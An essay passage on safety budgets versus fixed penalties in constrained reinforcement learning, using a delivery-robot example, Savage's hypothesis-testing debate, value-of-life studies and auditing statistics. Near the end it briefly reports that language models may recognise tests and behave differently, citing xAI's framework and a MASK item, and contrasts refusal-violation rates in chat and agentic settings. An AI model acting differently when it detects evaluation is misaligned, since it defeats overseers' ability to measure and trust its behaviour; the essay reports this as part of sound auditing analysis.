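- If both weights are exactly 1, it earns the same everywhere, so every policy is equally good, including the right one.

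The optimal weights are 1 and 1, and they tell the agent nothing about what to do.

Changing the exchange rate as the agent works can satisfy requirements that a fixed rate can't. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the agent in advance to act well at any value of the multiplier, then keep updating the multiplier while the agent works. The agent switches between policies and meets the requirements over time, so the policy it uses at any one moment doesn't have to meet them. They prove that the long-run averages satisfy every requirement with probability 1, and that reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the step size does. In a larger patrol problem, with four regions needing at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

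The method works because the multiplier is a kind of memory. If it starts at zero and never has to be stopped from going negative, then after any number of rounds

λ = η × (total collisions so far − total budget so far).

With a step size of 10, the delivery robot's multiplier reaches 200 only once the robot is 20 collisions over its cumulative budget. After that the excess stays near 20, so the average excess per hour shrinks as the robot keeps running, but the robot has still hit people about 20 more times than the budget allowed. Starting the multiplier at 200 would avoid most of those extra collisions, so knowing the implied rate can be useful even though it can't replace the budget.

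A more recent method, from *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), also gives the agent a record of its total harm so far, and adjusts each step's reward according to how that step changes the record. The adjustment is bounded, whereas an earlier approach discussed in the paper sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has broken the limit. In both, the penalty for an extra unit of harm depends on how much harm the agent has already done, so a single fixed rate can't represent it.

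How much should the ties worry a designer? With only four speeds, the robot could end up at one collision or three when the budget was two. If it had dozens of speeds, the tie might be between one with 1.9 collisions and one with 2.1, and few people would care which it chose. When only one policy is best at the optimal multiplier, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that the fixed weight recovers the right answer. They expect ties to be widespread, though, because a budget so often calls for randomness, which a fixed weight never needs. The blog post puts a limit on how much: with *n* constraints, some best policy randomises in at most *n* situations. (Ties are also part of a wider debate about whether one reward can express every goal, in which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that constrained goals can break two standard axioms of rational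 preference.)

### Budgets that no fixed rate can reach

So far, the best policy under the budget has also been the best, or tied for best, at the implied exchange rate. This depends on the trade-off curve being concave. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example where the curve isn't concave and the implied rate is misleading.

In a simple example, a dial *x* turns from 0 to π/2. The loss, which training minimizes, is cos(*x*), and the harm is sin(*x*). Turning the dial up reduces the loss from 1 to 0 and raises the harm from 0 to 1. With a ceiling of ε on harm, the best setting is sin(*x*) = ε, and the loss there is √(1 − ε²). The implied exchange rate is how fast this loss falls as the ceiling rises, which is ε/√(1 − ε²). For a ceiling of 0.6, the loss is 0.8 and the implied rate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

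Now drop the ceiling and charge 0.75 for each unit of harm, so that training minimises cos(*x*) + 0.75 sin(*x*):

| Dial | Loss | Harm | Loss + 0.75 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the way down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Where the budget sets it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| All the way up | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Training turns the dial all the way up, to a harm of 1. At the rate the budget implies, the budget's setting has the highest total of any position on the dial, which makes it the worst choice. Training turns the dial all the way up at any rate below 1 and all the way down at any rate above 1, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie. No rate produces a harm of 0.6 or any other value strictly between 0 and 1.

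The problem is that each unit of harm reduces the loss by more as the dial turns further. The first 0.6 units of harm reduce the loss by only 0.2, while the last 0.4 reduce it by 0.8. If an exchange rate makes turning the dial worthwhile at all, the best choice is to turn it all the way.

The proof that the curve is always concave assumes the agent can mix policies at random, so this example doesn't contradict it. If the agent could turn the dial all the way up 60% of the time and all the way down the rest, average harm would be 0.6 and average loss would be 0.4, half that of the best fixed setting. The trade-off curve would become a straight line with an implied rate of 1. So the example applies where mixing is impossible or unwanted.

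The same problem could arise with the delivery robot. Suppose its owner forbids random changes of speed, and engineers add a cautious setting with 1,100 deliveries and two collisions. With a budget of 2, cautious is the best single setting. Under a fixed rate, cautious scores at least as well as slow only if each collision cancels no more than 100 deliveries, and at least as well as medium only if each collision cancels at least 300, so no fixed rate makes cautious the best choice. If the owner allowed mixing, there would be no reason to use cautious, because an even mix of slow and medium makes 1,200 deliveries with the same two collisions.

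A moving multiplier can still find the right setting. On the dial problem, Ramirez and colleagues recovered it at every ceiling they tried, though they had to damp the updates to keep the multiplier from overshooting. They also note that a designer can't easily check in advance whether the curve bends the wrong way near a given ceiling, because checking requires knowing the curve there, which means solving the budget problem first.

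### The same budget in a different environment

Even when the curve is concave and a rate would work, the rate a budget implies is specific to one robot and the streets it runs on. Suppose better sensors halve the collisions at every speed, to 0.5 per thousand hours at slow, 1.5 at medium and 4 at fast. A budget of 2 used to require a mix of slow and medium. Now the robot can run at medium speed for four hours in five and fast for the fifth, which makes 1,440 deliveries. Going from medium to fast adds 200 deliveries and 2.5 collisions, so the implied rate has fallen from 200 deliveries per collision to 80, even though the budget is the same.

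If the designer had fixed the rate at 100, medium would still score highest with the better sensors, at 1,400 − 150 = 1,250 against 1,200 for fast. Deliveries would stay at 1,400 and collisions would fall from 3 to 1.5. Under the budget, the better sensors instead increase deliveries without reducing collisions.

The table also includes two other variations on the original robot's case. In one, icy pavements raise collisions by half at every speed. In the other, quicker loading doubles deliveries.

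| Conditions | Most deliveries with a budget of 2 | Implied rate | Collisions at a fixed rate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200 | 200 | 3 |
| Better sensors | 1,440 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Icy pavements | 1,067 | 133 | 4.5 |
| Quicker loading | 2,400 | 400 | 3 |

Better sensors make the robot safer and ice makes it more dangerous, but both lower the implied rate. On ice, the step from slow to medium still adds 400 deliveries but adds three collisions instead of two, so there are fewer extra deliveries per extra collision. Quicker loading doubles the implied rate without changing how the robot moves or whom it hits. A designer who saw only the change in the implied rate couldn't tell what had caused it.

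At a fixed rate, better sensors do not always reduce collisions. At 60 deliveries per collision, the original robot runs at medium speed and has three collisions. With the new sensors, fast scores 1,600 − 240 = 1,360 and medium scores only 1,310, so the robot speeds up and has four. Going faster adds fewer collisions with better sensors, so at some rates the robot speeds up enough to cancel the improvement.

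The exchange rate that a budget implies can depend as much on where the agent starts as on how it moves. In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right. Moving gains a point of reward but loses a point on a second measure, whose average mustn't fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right gains a point on both. If fewer than half of the runs start on the left, the agent can always move, so the limit doesn't bind and the implied rate is zero. If more than half start there, the agent has to stay put in some of those runs (a third of them when 60% start on the left). Loosening the limit slightly would then add an equal amount of reward, so the rate is 1.

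*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies this dependence, which forces engineers to solve a constrained problem again whenever the starting conditions change. An ordinary problem doesn't need this, because it has one policy that is best from every start. Tercan and Ozay show that the old multiplier still gives an upper limit on the reward attainable from a new start, and in their tests this limit was tighter than two alternatives. The same calculation can also give an upper limit on the reward under a looser or tighter budget. Work on the subject goes back at least to Shwartz and Altman (1991), who used a linear programme to study how the best policy and its performance respond to changes in a problem's parameters.

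Researchers who use fixed rates have to choose them task by task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in each simulated environment to find one that reduced violations without giving up too much reward. In one environment, where a simulated car drives to a goal, none of the eight qualified, so the paper used 0.3, whose reward came closest to being acceptable. The largest budget also varied, from 15 in some environments to 50 in others. But a budget of 15 has a meaning before anyone trains an agent, even though the rate it implies doesn't have a value yet.

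Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the weights that would reproduce a budget's solution depend on how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually doesn't know these probabilities. When their patrolling agent had to cover four regions, the multipliers were higher for the requirements that were harder to satisfy. A multiplier therefore measures how hard a level is to meet in a given environment, and the designer can't determine it from the level alone.

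So a designer who writes "two collisions per thousand hours" before training hasn't chosen an exchange rate of 200 over 80 or 400. The rate depends on the budget, the sensors, the pavement and the loading time, and someone has to solve the problem to find it. Even then, a multiplier from a real training run is only an estimate, as the drift in Han's multiplier showed. Once there is a reasonable estimate, though, the designer knows roughly how many deliveries the last permitted collision made possible, and can keep the budget or change it.

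## Whether unstated exchange rates do damage

Critics of safety budgets argue that a designer who keeps a budget of two collisions, knowing that the second one made about 200 deliveries possible, has shown how they value a collision relative to deliveries. They also argue that designers who never check this implied exchange rate will set conflicting budgets, giving up many deliveries to prevent a collision in one place while refusing to give up a few to prevent one elsewhere. These arguments need separate treatment because conflicting budgets can waste deliveries even if no budget shows what anybody values.

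### Two sites with the same budget

Suppose a company runs the original delivery robot at one site and the robot with better sensors at another. Each works 1,000 hours on a budget of two collisions. At that budget, the original robot gives up deliveries at a rate of 200 per collision avoided, and the robot with better sensors at a rate of 80. The company can make more deliveries with the same total budget by moving some of it to the original robot's site.

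| Budget, original robot | Budget, better sensors | Deliveries, original robot | Deliveries, better sensors | Total deliveries | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 2,640 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 2,700 | 4 |
| 2.2 | 1.5 | 1,240 | 1,400 | 2,640 | 3.7 |

Moving half a collision from the second site to the first gains 100 deliveries at the first and loses 40 at the second, so the company makes 60 more deliveries with the same number of collisions. It could instead keep making 2,640 deliveries and have 0.3 fewer collisions. Moving more than half a collision would be a mistake, because below 1.5 collisions the robot with better sensors loses 400 deliveries for each collision avoided.

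The company can reach this result without saying how many deliveries a collision is worth, as long as it agrees that a collision is equally bad at both sites.

A defender of budgets can easily fix this by giving the two robots a single budget of four collisions. Training would then use one multiplier for both, and at the best solution that multiplier is 200 and the split is 2.5 and 1.5. So the waste comes from dividing the budget without considering the rates, and a company can avoid it without stating a price. But it would have to pool its budgets across seasons and products as well as sites. A robot with a budget of two collisions in dry months and two in icy months has the same problem, since its implied rate is 200 in dry months and 133 in icy ones. Pooling also can't help with different kinds of harm, because a company can't add collisions with people to collisions with garden walls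 without first deciding how many wall collisions are as bad as one collision with a person.

The loss here is modest, about 2% of deliveries. In general, the gain from moving a small amount of budget is that amount times the difference between the two rates, so similar robots on similar streets lose little from separate budgets.

### The same quarrel in statistics

Statisticians had this argument long before anyone trained a robot by reward. An experimenter testing a drug can make a false alarm (announcing an effect that doesn't exist) or a miss (overlooking one that does). The Neyman-Pearson approach is to cap the false alarm rate, usually at 5%, and then choose the test with the fewest misses. This has the same form as a safety budget, with false alarms as the harm.

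At a London seminar in 1959, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that a fixed cap on false alarms implies an exchange rate for them, and that this rate changes with the size of the experiment. He allowed that Neyman and Pearson might never have held the view named after them. The seminar was published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962).

Suppose an experimenter is testing a drug. The measurements have a mean of 0 if the drug does nothing and 1 if it works, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The average of *n* measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the experimenter announces an effect only when the average is above 1.645/√*n*.

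Raising that threshold slightly would avoid some false alarms and add some misses. The number of misses added per false alarm avoided is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, meaning how much more probable an average of exactly that size is if the drug works than if it doesn't. For an average of *x* the ratio is *e*^(*n*(*x* − ½)), and putting in the threshold gives

misses added per false alarm avoided = *e*^(1.645√*n* − *n*/2).

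| Measurements | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Misses per false alarm, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 5% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.24 |

If the drug is as likely to work as not, an experimenter who accepts a 5% false alarm rate in the small experiment is treating a false alarm as about 3.6 times as bad as a miss. If the same experimenter accepts 5% with 16 measurements, they are treating a miss as about four times as bad as a false alarm, even though the drug and the consequences of being wrong about it are the same.

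Savage, who shared the credit with Dennis Lindley, argued that a consistent person can have only one exchange rate between the two kinds of error. If you are indifferent between two tests, each with its own pair of error rates, you shouldn't mind letting a coin toss choose between them. The coin toss creates a third test, whose error rates lie on the straight line between the other two, so you must be indifferent among all three. Similar reasoning shows that all your lines of indifference are straight and parallel. You can choose only their slope, which Savage called a "rate of exchange". If someone then offers you a larger experiment, you should keep the same rate of exchange and let both error rates fall.

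Savage contrasted this with bread and wine, where a person's willingness to trade one for the other can change in any way with how much they have of each. Collisions and deliveries are like error rates for someone who is content to judge both by their averages, and Savage's argument applies to that person. A plain safety budget already judges collisions this way, because it limits their average and so treats an even chance of one collision or three as equal to two. The argument doesn't apply to someone who rejects that equivalence because they think the third collision is worse than the first.

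Egon Pearson, who was at the seminar, objected that people may find it hard to state their rate. Savage agreed, but replied that "the difficulty of a choice does not make it escapable". He also thought that people often need to know their rate only to within a factor of 5 or 10, or even 100, since a large experiment usually gives a clear answer at any rate in that range.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) later restated the objection in terms of betting. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, they treated a preference for one test over another as a willingness to accept a particular bet. They proved that a scientist who uses the 5% level at every sample size is willing to accept a combination of bets that is sure to lose. They also measured how fast such a scientist would lose, to distinguish slight from gross inconsistency.

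Scientists who use the 5% level have mostly dismissed this, arguing that they don't bet. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, thinks they are justified, because the proof multiplies the bets by arbitrary numbers and nothing a scientist does in a laboratory corresponds to performing a test 0.7 times. But Malinsky also uses the theorem to make an objection that doesn't depend on betting. Scientists already prefer one test to another if it has fewer errors of both kinds, and applying that preference to several experiments taken together rules out the fixed 5% level.

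In the example above, suppose a laboratory runs equal numbers of experiments with four measurements and with 16. It could allow 8.5% false alarms in the small experiments and 1.5% in the large ones, instead of 5% in each. Among 100 experiments of each size on drugs that don't work, there would still be ten false alarms. Among 100 of each size on drugs that do work, misses would fall from about 37 to about 30. The two robots had the same problem, but the saving is larger here because the implied exchange rates differ fifteenfold.

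Particle physicists have a much stricter cap. Their journals generally accept a claim to have observed a new particle only if the chance of a false alarm is below about three in ten million, however much data the experiment has collected. Malinsky considers this wasteful for the same reason, though physicists can reply that more data have often overturned claims with weaker evidence.

#### What the price is made of

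The rate in these examples isn't purely a valuation. Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, asked Savage in January 1962 whether a given likelihood ratio means the same thing in every problem. Greenhouse (2012), in *On becoming a Bayesian*, prints the reply. The ratio at which a person should change their decision, Savage wrote, depends on the losses from each mistake and also on how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. In symbols,

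rate = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (probability of no effect ÷ probability of an effect).

Savage illustrated this with three people who each get ten out of ten. A woman identifies how the tea in ten pairs of cups was made, a professor of music tells ten pages of Mozart from ten pages of Haydn, and a drunk on a train calls ten coin tosses. In each case, guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Savage remained open-minded about the woman, was entirely convinced by the professor, and was sure that the drunk had been lucky.

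An experimenter who uses a 5% cap in both small and large experiments might still be consistent if they run large experiments only on drugs that already look promising. In the example, the odds that the drug works would have to be 15 times higher for the large experiments than for the small ones. That could happen, but a fixed cap doesn't make it more likely.

Cornfield later became a leading advocate in medical statistics of the Bayesian approach, which starts from such prior probabilities. Canadian ecologists have since revived the proposal to weigh both errors, suggesting that researchers set the false alarm rate according to how serious each kind of mistake is. In *How to test hypotheses if you must*, Grieve (2015) showed that adopting their method in drug development leads directly to Bayesian methods.

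Savage's case depends on the claim that an exchange rate carries over from one problem to the next, whereas a cap doesn't. Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, similarly conjecture that a learned description of unacceptable behaviour will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a robot shouldn't strike a human whatever it is building. Their argument supports reusing the definition of the harm, which a designer needs under either method. It doesn't show that the permitted number of strikes should stay the same when the task changes.

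### What public safety rules imply

Governments adopt many separate safety measures, and economists have worked out the prices these imply. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published analyses of 587 ways to reduce the risk of early death in the United States and, where they could, revised the estimates to measure net cost per year of life saved in the same way. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The median cost per year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

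One of the expensive measures was controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. It cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade. The think tank NCPA puts that at $5.4 million per year of life saved. A follow-up by the same Harvard group looked at 185 measures and how widely the country had adopted them. It led to the much-repeated estimate that moving money to the more cost-effective measures could double the years of life saved.

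These figures are the best-known evidence that unstated prices do damage, but they may overstate it. The list of 587 includes every measure that somebody had analysed, whether or not it was adopted, so officials may have sensibly rejected one priced at $10 billion per year of life. People may also want more protection from a poison in their water than from a risk they choose to run, and a wide range of prices is wasteful only to the extent that the measures serve the same purpose. Still, only a very strong preference of that kind would justify paying about 150 times as much per year of life to control toxic substances as for medicine.

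Speed limits are closer to a safety budget, although they cap speed rather than deaths, because a legislature sets a ceiling and the deaths and journey times follow from it. From 1974 to 1987 the United States had a national limit of 55 miles per hour. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* completed the calculations of a committee that had studied the limit, and separated rural interstates from other roads. Over a range of plausible values for drivers' time, saving a life with the limit cost much more on rural interstates than elsewhere. A single ceiling had produced very different costs on different roads, as it did for the two robots.

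In 1987 Congress let the states raise the speed limit to 65 mph on rural interstates only, and 40 did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, used this change to observe what the public would accept. They had reliable data for 21 of the 40 states, and for seven that kept the old limit. Drivers slow down on dangerous roads, which distorts a direct comparison of speeds and deaths, so they used the change in the law to isolate the effect of speed. The new limit raised speeds by about 4% and death rates by roughly 35%, so drivers gained about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Valued at the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

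This figure is an upper bound on how much the adopting states valued a life, not an estimate of that value. A state that valued a life at $1 million or $1.5 million would have raised the speed limit, while one that valued it at $5 million would have kept the limit at 55 mph.

Federal agencies have used far higher figures. Vox observed that raising the limits was a large net loss for society at the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $7.4 million. Inflation explains only a little of the gap. The gap is a strong example for critics of unstated prices, though state legislatures and a federal agency answer to different people and don't have to agree.

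In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated the figure for each of the 21 states. The results ranged from minus $1.1 million in Arkansas to $9.7 million in Wisconsin. The extreme figures were also the least precise, and a statistical test could not reject the possibility that the underlying trade-off between time and deaths was the same in every state. The range is therefore weak evidence that Wisconsin drivers gained far more time per death than drivers elsewhere. Similarly, two training runs of an agent can end with very different multipliers because of noise, and a company that moved its budget between sites based on that difference might gain nothing.

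### Budgets chosen without seeing the curve

A designer who never saw the trade-off curve didn't choose its slope, which is an objection to the critics' other charge, that a budget shows what its author values. The same designer wrote "two collisions" at both sites. If that expressed a valuation, the designer would have to think a collision is worth 200 deliveries at one site and 80 at the other. Much more likely, the designer had neither number in mind.

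Ashenfelter and Greenstone accept that a choice made in ignorance reveals little, so to read a speed limit as a valuation, they assume that legislators knew what a higher limit would do. They also assume that legislators' decisions reflected the preferences of a driver near the middle of the range. They defend these assumptions by noting that a 1984 National Research Council report summarising the evidence on speed and deaths had circulated widely, and that no state that raised its limit later reversed the increase.

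Critics can answer, as Savage answered Pearson, that the designer's choice implied an exchange rate whether or not the designer knew it. They are right about the consequences, since the company loses its 60 deliveries either way, but wrong about the designer's values. Someone who buys a coat without looking at the price tag has still spent the money, but a shop assistant can't infer from the purchase what the coat was worth to them.

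The critics' inference is much stronger once the designer has seen the curve, because keeping the budget unchanged is then an informed decision.

### Limits that come from law or duty

Some designers know the trade-off curve but don't choose a point on it, because a law or contract fixes the level. Keeping to a legal limit of two collisions shows only that the designer obeys the law. Critics reply that someone must have chosen the limit, so the valuation is the legislature's. But legislatures set limits for many reasons. Congress imposed the 55-mph speed limit in 1974 to save fuel, so anyone who took it as a statement about the value of life would have misread it.

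A limit may also be something the company owes to each person it puts at risk. Under the swap between the two sites, collisions near the original robot rise by a quarter, from two to 2.5, so that the company can make extra deliveries. People who live there might say that they were promised the same protection as everyone else, and that a lower rate on the other side of town doesn't compensate them. On this view, equal treatment justifies giving up the 60 extra deliveries.

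Critics have two good answers. The first is that equal budgets are a poor way to treat people equally. If four times as many people walk past one robot as past the other, a budget of two collisions at each site exposes each person at the quieter site to four times the risk. A company that wants to protect individuals should cap each person's risk, which would require different budgets at the two sites. The second answer is that a duty to keep everyone's risk below a limit doesn't settle what to do below that limit. British rules on workplace risk, for instance, require employers to keep weighing risk against cost below the upper limit, so an exchange rate could still be used there.

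These answers don't settle the objection. Where the limit really is a right, the people who hold it can refuse to trade it away, and the slope of the curve at that limit measures how much others give up to respect the right rather than what a collision is worth.

### Harm that stops mattering

If a harm has the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe, below which reducing it further hardly matters, the slope at the budget isn't the exchange rate for that harm. They chose constraints over a weighted sum of objectives partly because the weighted sum has no standard way to represent such a point.

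A company could be right to set a budget of two collisions at both sites if it values collisions at each site separately and harm matters less to it below two collisions than above. For two to be the best budget for the original robot, avoiding a collision must be worth at most 200 deliveries just below the limit and at least 200 just above it. For the robot with better sensors, the threshold is 80 deliveries. Both conditions hold if avoiding a collision is worth at most 80 deliveries up to the second collision and at least 200 after that. By those values, moving half a collision from one site's budget to the other's would make things worse.

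The critics ask whether anybody believes in such a jump. A jump is believable for noise that nobody can hear below a certain volume. For collisions, the company would have to explain why harm becomes at least two and a half times as serious at exactly two per thousand hours. If the seriousness rises smoothly instead, there is only one exchange rate at two collisions, so the two budgets conflict after all.

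Taken literally, a budget describes an even sharper jump. Suppose someone ranks policies first by whether they meet the limit and then, among those that do, by how many deliveries they make. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that no weighted sum of reward and harm reproduces this ranking, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the limit. So a person who really ranks policies this way has no exchange rate for a critic to discover.

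But the ranking is hard to defend for the delivery robot. It places a policy with two collisions and 1,001 deliveries above one with one collision and 1,000 deliveries, which trades an extra collision for one extra delivery. If policies over the limit are ranked by fewest collisions, as in Skalse and Abate's version, it also places a parked robot above a robot with 2.01 collisions and 1,202 deliveries. Few designers would agree with either comparison if asked.

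A proponent might reply that the designer only needs the best policy and can ignore how the others rank. Skalse and Abate explain why the rest of the ranking matters. In a complicated task, training rarely finds the best policy, so the designer will have to choose among imperfect ones. (They agree that if the aim is just to make one given policy come out best, some reward can usually do it.)

### Goods without a common measure

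Some philosophers doubt that every pair of goods has an exchange rate. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test. If neither of two options seems better, and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it better than the other, then they weren't equally good to begin with, because the improvement would have tipped the balance. Raz called such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepts that such cases exist but argues that the options can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

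The delivery robot's designer may be in this position. Suppose the designer can't decide between slow, which makes 1,000 deliveries with one collision, and medium, which makes 1,400 with three, and then learns that medium would make 1,410. This probably wouldn't settle the choice. But if the designer had considered the two options exactly equal, at a rate of 200 deliveries per collision, ten more deliveries should have settled it. A designer like this has at most a range of acceptable rates, so choosing a budget doesn't show that they hold the particular rate it implies.

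Raz goes further and holds that refusing to trade some goods is part of valuing them. In his view, people who would put a cash price on a friendship don't understand what a friend is. A company might likewise say that refusing to trade away the safety of passers-by is part of valuing it.

Critics can reply that a company unwilling to trade any safety for the robot's work would leave the robot parked. Running the robot shows that the company makes this trade, but not that it has an exchange rate. A person can choose between two careers without believing that either is worth a definite amount of the other.

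The two-site example gives the critics a better reply, because it doesn't compare collisions with deliveries. Both 80 and 200 may lie within the designer's acceptable range, so neither budget is a mistake on its own. Together, though, the budgets result in 60 fewer deliveries than is possible with the same number of collisions. Someone who believes that some goods are incommensurable has as much reason as anyone else to want those deliveries. The only people with grounds to refuse the swap are those who think that collisions at the two sites aren't interchangeable, either because of a duty to the people there or because harm matters more above the limit.

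### When a budget does show what its author values

We can therefore infer a valuation from a budget only if whoever set it knew roughly what other budgets would allow and was free to choose one of them. The budget must also bind, and the reason for it must be the harm itself, not fuel or fairness. Legislators who raised the speed limit in 1987 come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an engineer who copies a level from a contract doesn't, and neither do researchers who choose a ceiling to give their algorithms a nontrivial problem.

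Even when these conditions hold, the choice usually gives only a range or a limit for the exchange rate. The states' decisions gave only an upper limit, because each state was choosing between two speeds. A designer who sees the robot's whole curve and picks the point at three collisions could have any exchange rate from 40 to 200 deliveries per collision.

A designer might instead see the whole curve and pick two collisions. If they had a constant exchange rate, it would have to be exactly 200, and they would be just as happy with 1.1 or 2.9 collisions. A firm and informed preference for two therefore suggests that the designer has no constant rate and minds each further collision more than the last. In that case, 200 is about how much they mind a collision when the robot is already having two. An engineer who wrote 200 into the reward as a fixed penalty would penalize the first collision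 more than the designer wants and the eighth less.

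## What an auditor can check

An auditor here is anyone outside the design team, such as a customer, regulator or neighbour, who checks whether an agent behaves as its maker says it does. Auditors can count collisions, but they can't see how much weight a designer privately gives to one. Proponents of safety budgets say this makes budgets easier to audit than exchange rates.

### A claim that can be false

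Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated level is a true or false claim about the model, so other people can check, report and dispute it. A developer who wants to relax the requirement has to change the stated level, and others can see the change. With a penalty, the developer can relax the requirement just as much by lowering the weight, which looks like ordinary tuning. One of their examples is a classifier that must have no fairness gap. Its developers could accept a small gap in return for better accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

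They also grant that anyone can measure the harm a penalty-trained model does, but object that there is no stated level to compare it with. A company can state one. Suppose it trains the delivery robot with a fixed penalty of 100 deliveries, measures three collisions per thousand hours, and promises customers no more than three. An auditor can check that promise without knowing the penalty. Another company might train its robot on a budget of two and never publish the number. It has promised nothing, and can raise the budget to four as quietly as it could lower a penalty. The argument is therefore a good reason to publish a level, however the company trained the robot.

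Publishing the penalty would also make changes to it visible, but it is a less reliable check than publishing a ceiling. If a delivery earns one point and a collision loses 100, a collision cancels 100 deliveries. The company could reduce that to 50 by awarding two points per delivery, without changing the published penalty. An auditor would notice this only by inspecting the whole reward, which may have many terms. Ceilings have an advantage here because a ceiling of two collisions means the same thing however the program scores deliveries.

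### How much evidence a check takes

A claim can be true or false without anyone being able to find out which. Suppose a chatbot's developer says that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is unsafe, and an auditor reads *n* answers and finds none that are. If the true rate were *p*, and each answer were independent of the others, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

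(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the auditor needs roughly 3/*p* answers. When *p* is one in 100,000, the exact figure is 299,572. If one answer is unsafe, the auditor needs about 474,000.

Somebody also has to judge all those answers. A program that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would flag about 300 safe answers, and people would have to check each one. They would still not know how many unsafe answers the program had missed.

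In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the number of miles self-driving cars would have to cover to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
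|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from random variation in counts. A count of *x* deaths has a standard deviation of about √*x*, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96√*x*. That margin is 20% of *x* when *x* is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

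Kalra and Paddock estimated that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and recommended adding simulations, focused tests and pilot schemes. Miles driven with last year's software are also weak evidence about this year's. Kalra and Paddock wanted regulations that change as evidence comes in, partly because the cars keep changing.

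Common harms are much easier to check. Suppose an auditor watches the delivery robot for 10,000 hours. A robot exactly at its limit of two collisions per thousand hours would average 20 collisions in that time. If collisions are independent, it would have 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a count that low is good evidence that the robot is under its limit. It would have 29 or more only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the robot is over its limit. A count from 13 to 28 is inconclusive.

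Because the inconclusive range is so wide, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must prove that its robot is under the limit, even the slow robot, with half the permitted collisions, fails about one time in five. If the auditor must prove that a robot is over the limit, one that exceeds it by 25% passes about three times in four.

Training to a budget makes the company's task harder. A robot that uses its whole budget has a true rate exactly at the limit, so it almost always fails a test that requires proof that the rate is below the limit. A longer test doesn't help. A company that expects such a test should train its robot to a stricter limit than the one it publishes.

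### From training to use

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They add that penalties don't solve this either. The delivery robot that mixes slow and medium speeds has two collisions per thousand hours on dry pavements but three on ice. The company's training records would still be accurate, but an auditor who read only those would wrongly conclude that the robot complied.

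Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, acknowledges in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that a system may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, when it recognises a testing environment. The framework relies partly on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one MASK item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A reader of the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which includes the item, commented that any recent model would realise this was a test.

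Results also vary with the kind of test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated its refusal rules at a rate of 0.00, rounded to two decimals, when given harmful requests in chat. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests to a model working as an agent, the rate was 0.30. A developer could truthfully advertise the chat figure to customers who plan to use the model as an agent, even though the AgentHarm figure matters more for that use.

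### Lowering the count without lowering the harm

A company that has to stay under a published ceiling has a reason to keep its count of harms down, and it can do that without preventing any. It might, for instance, count a contact as a collision only above a certain force.

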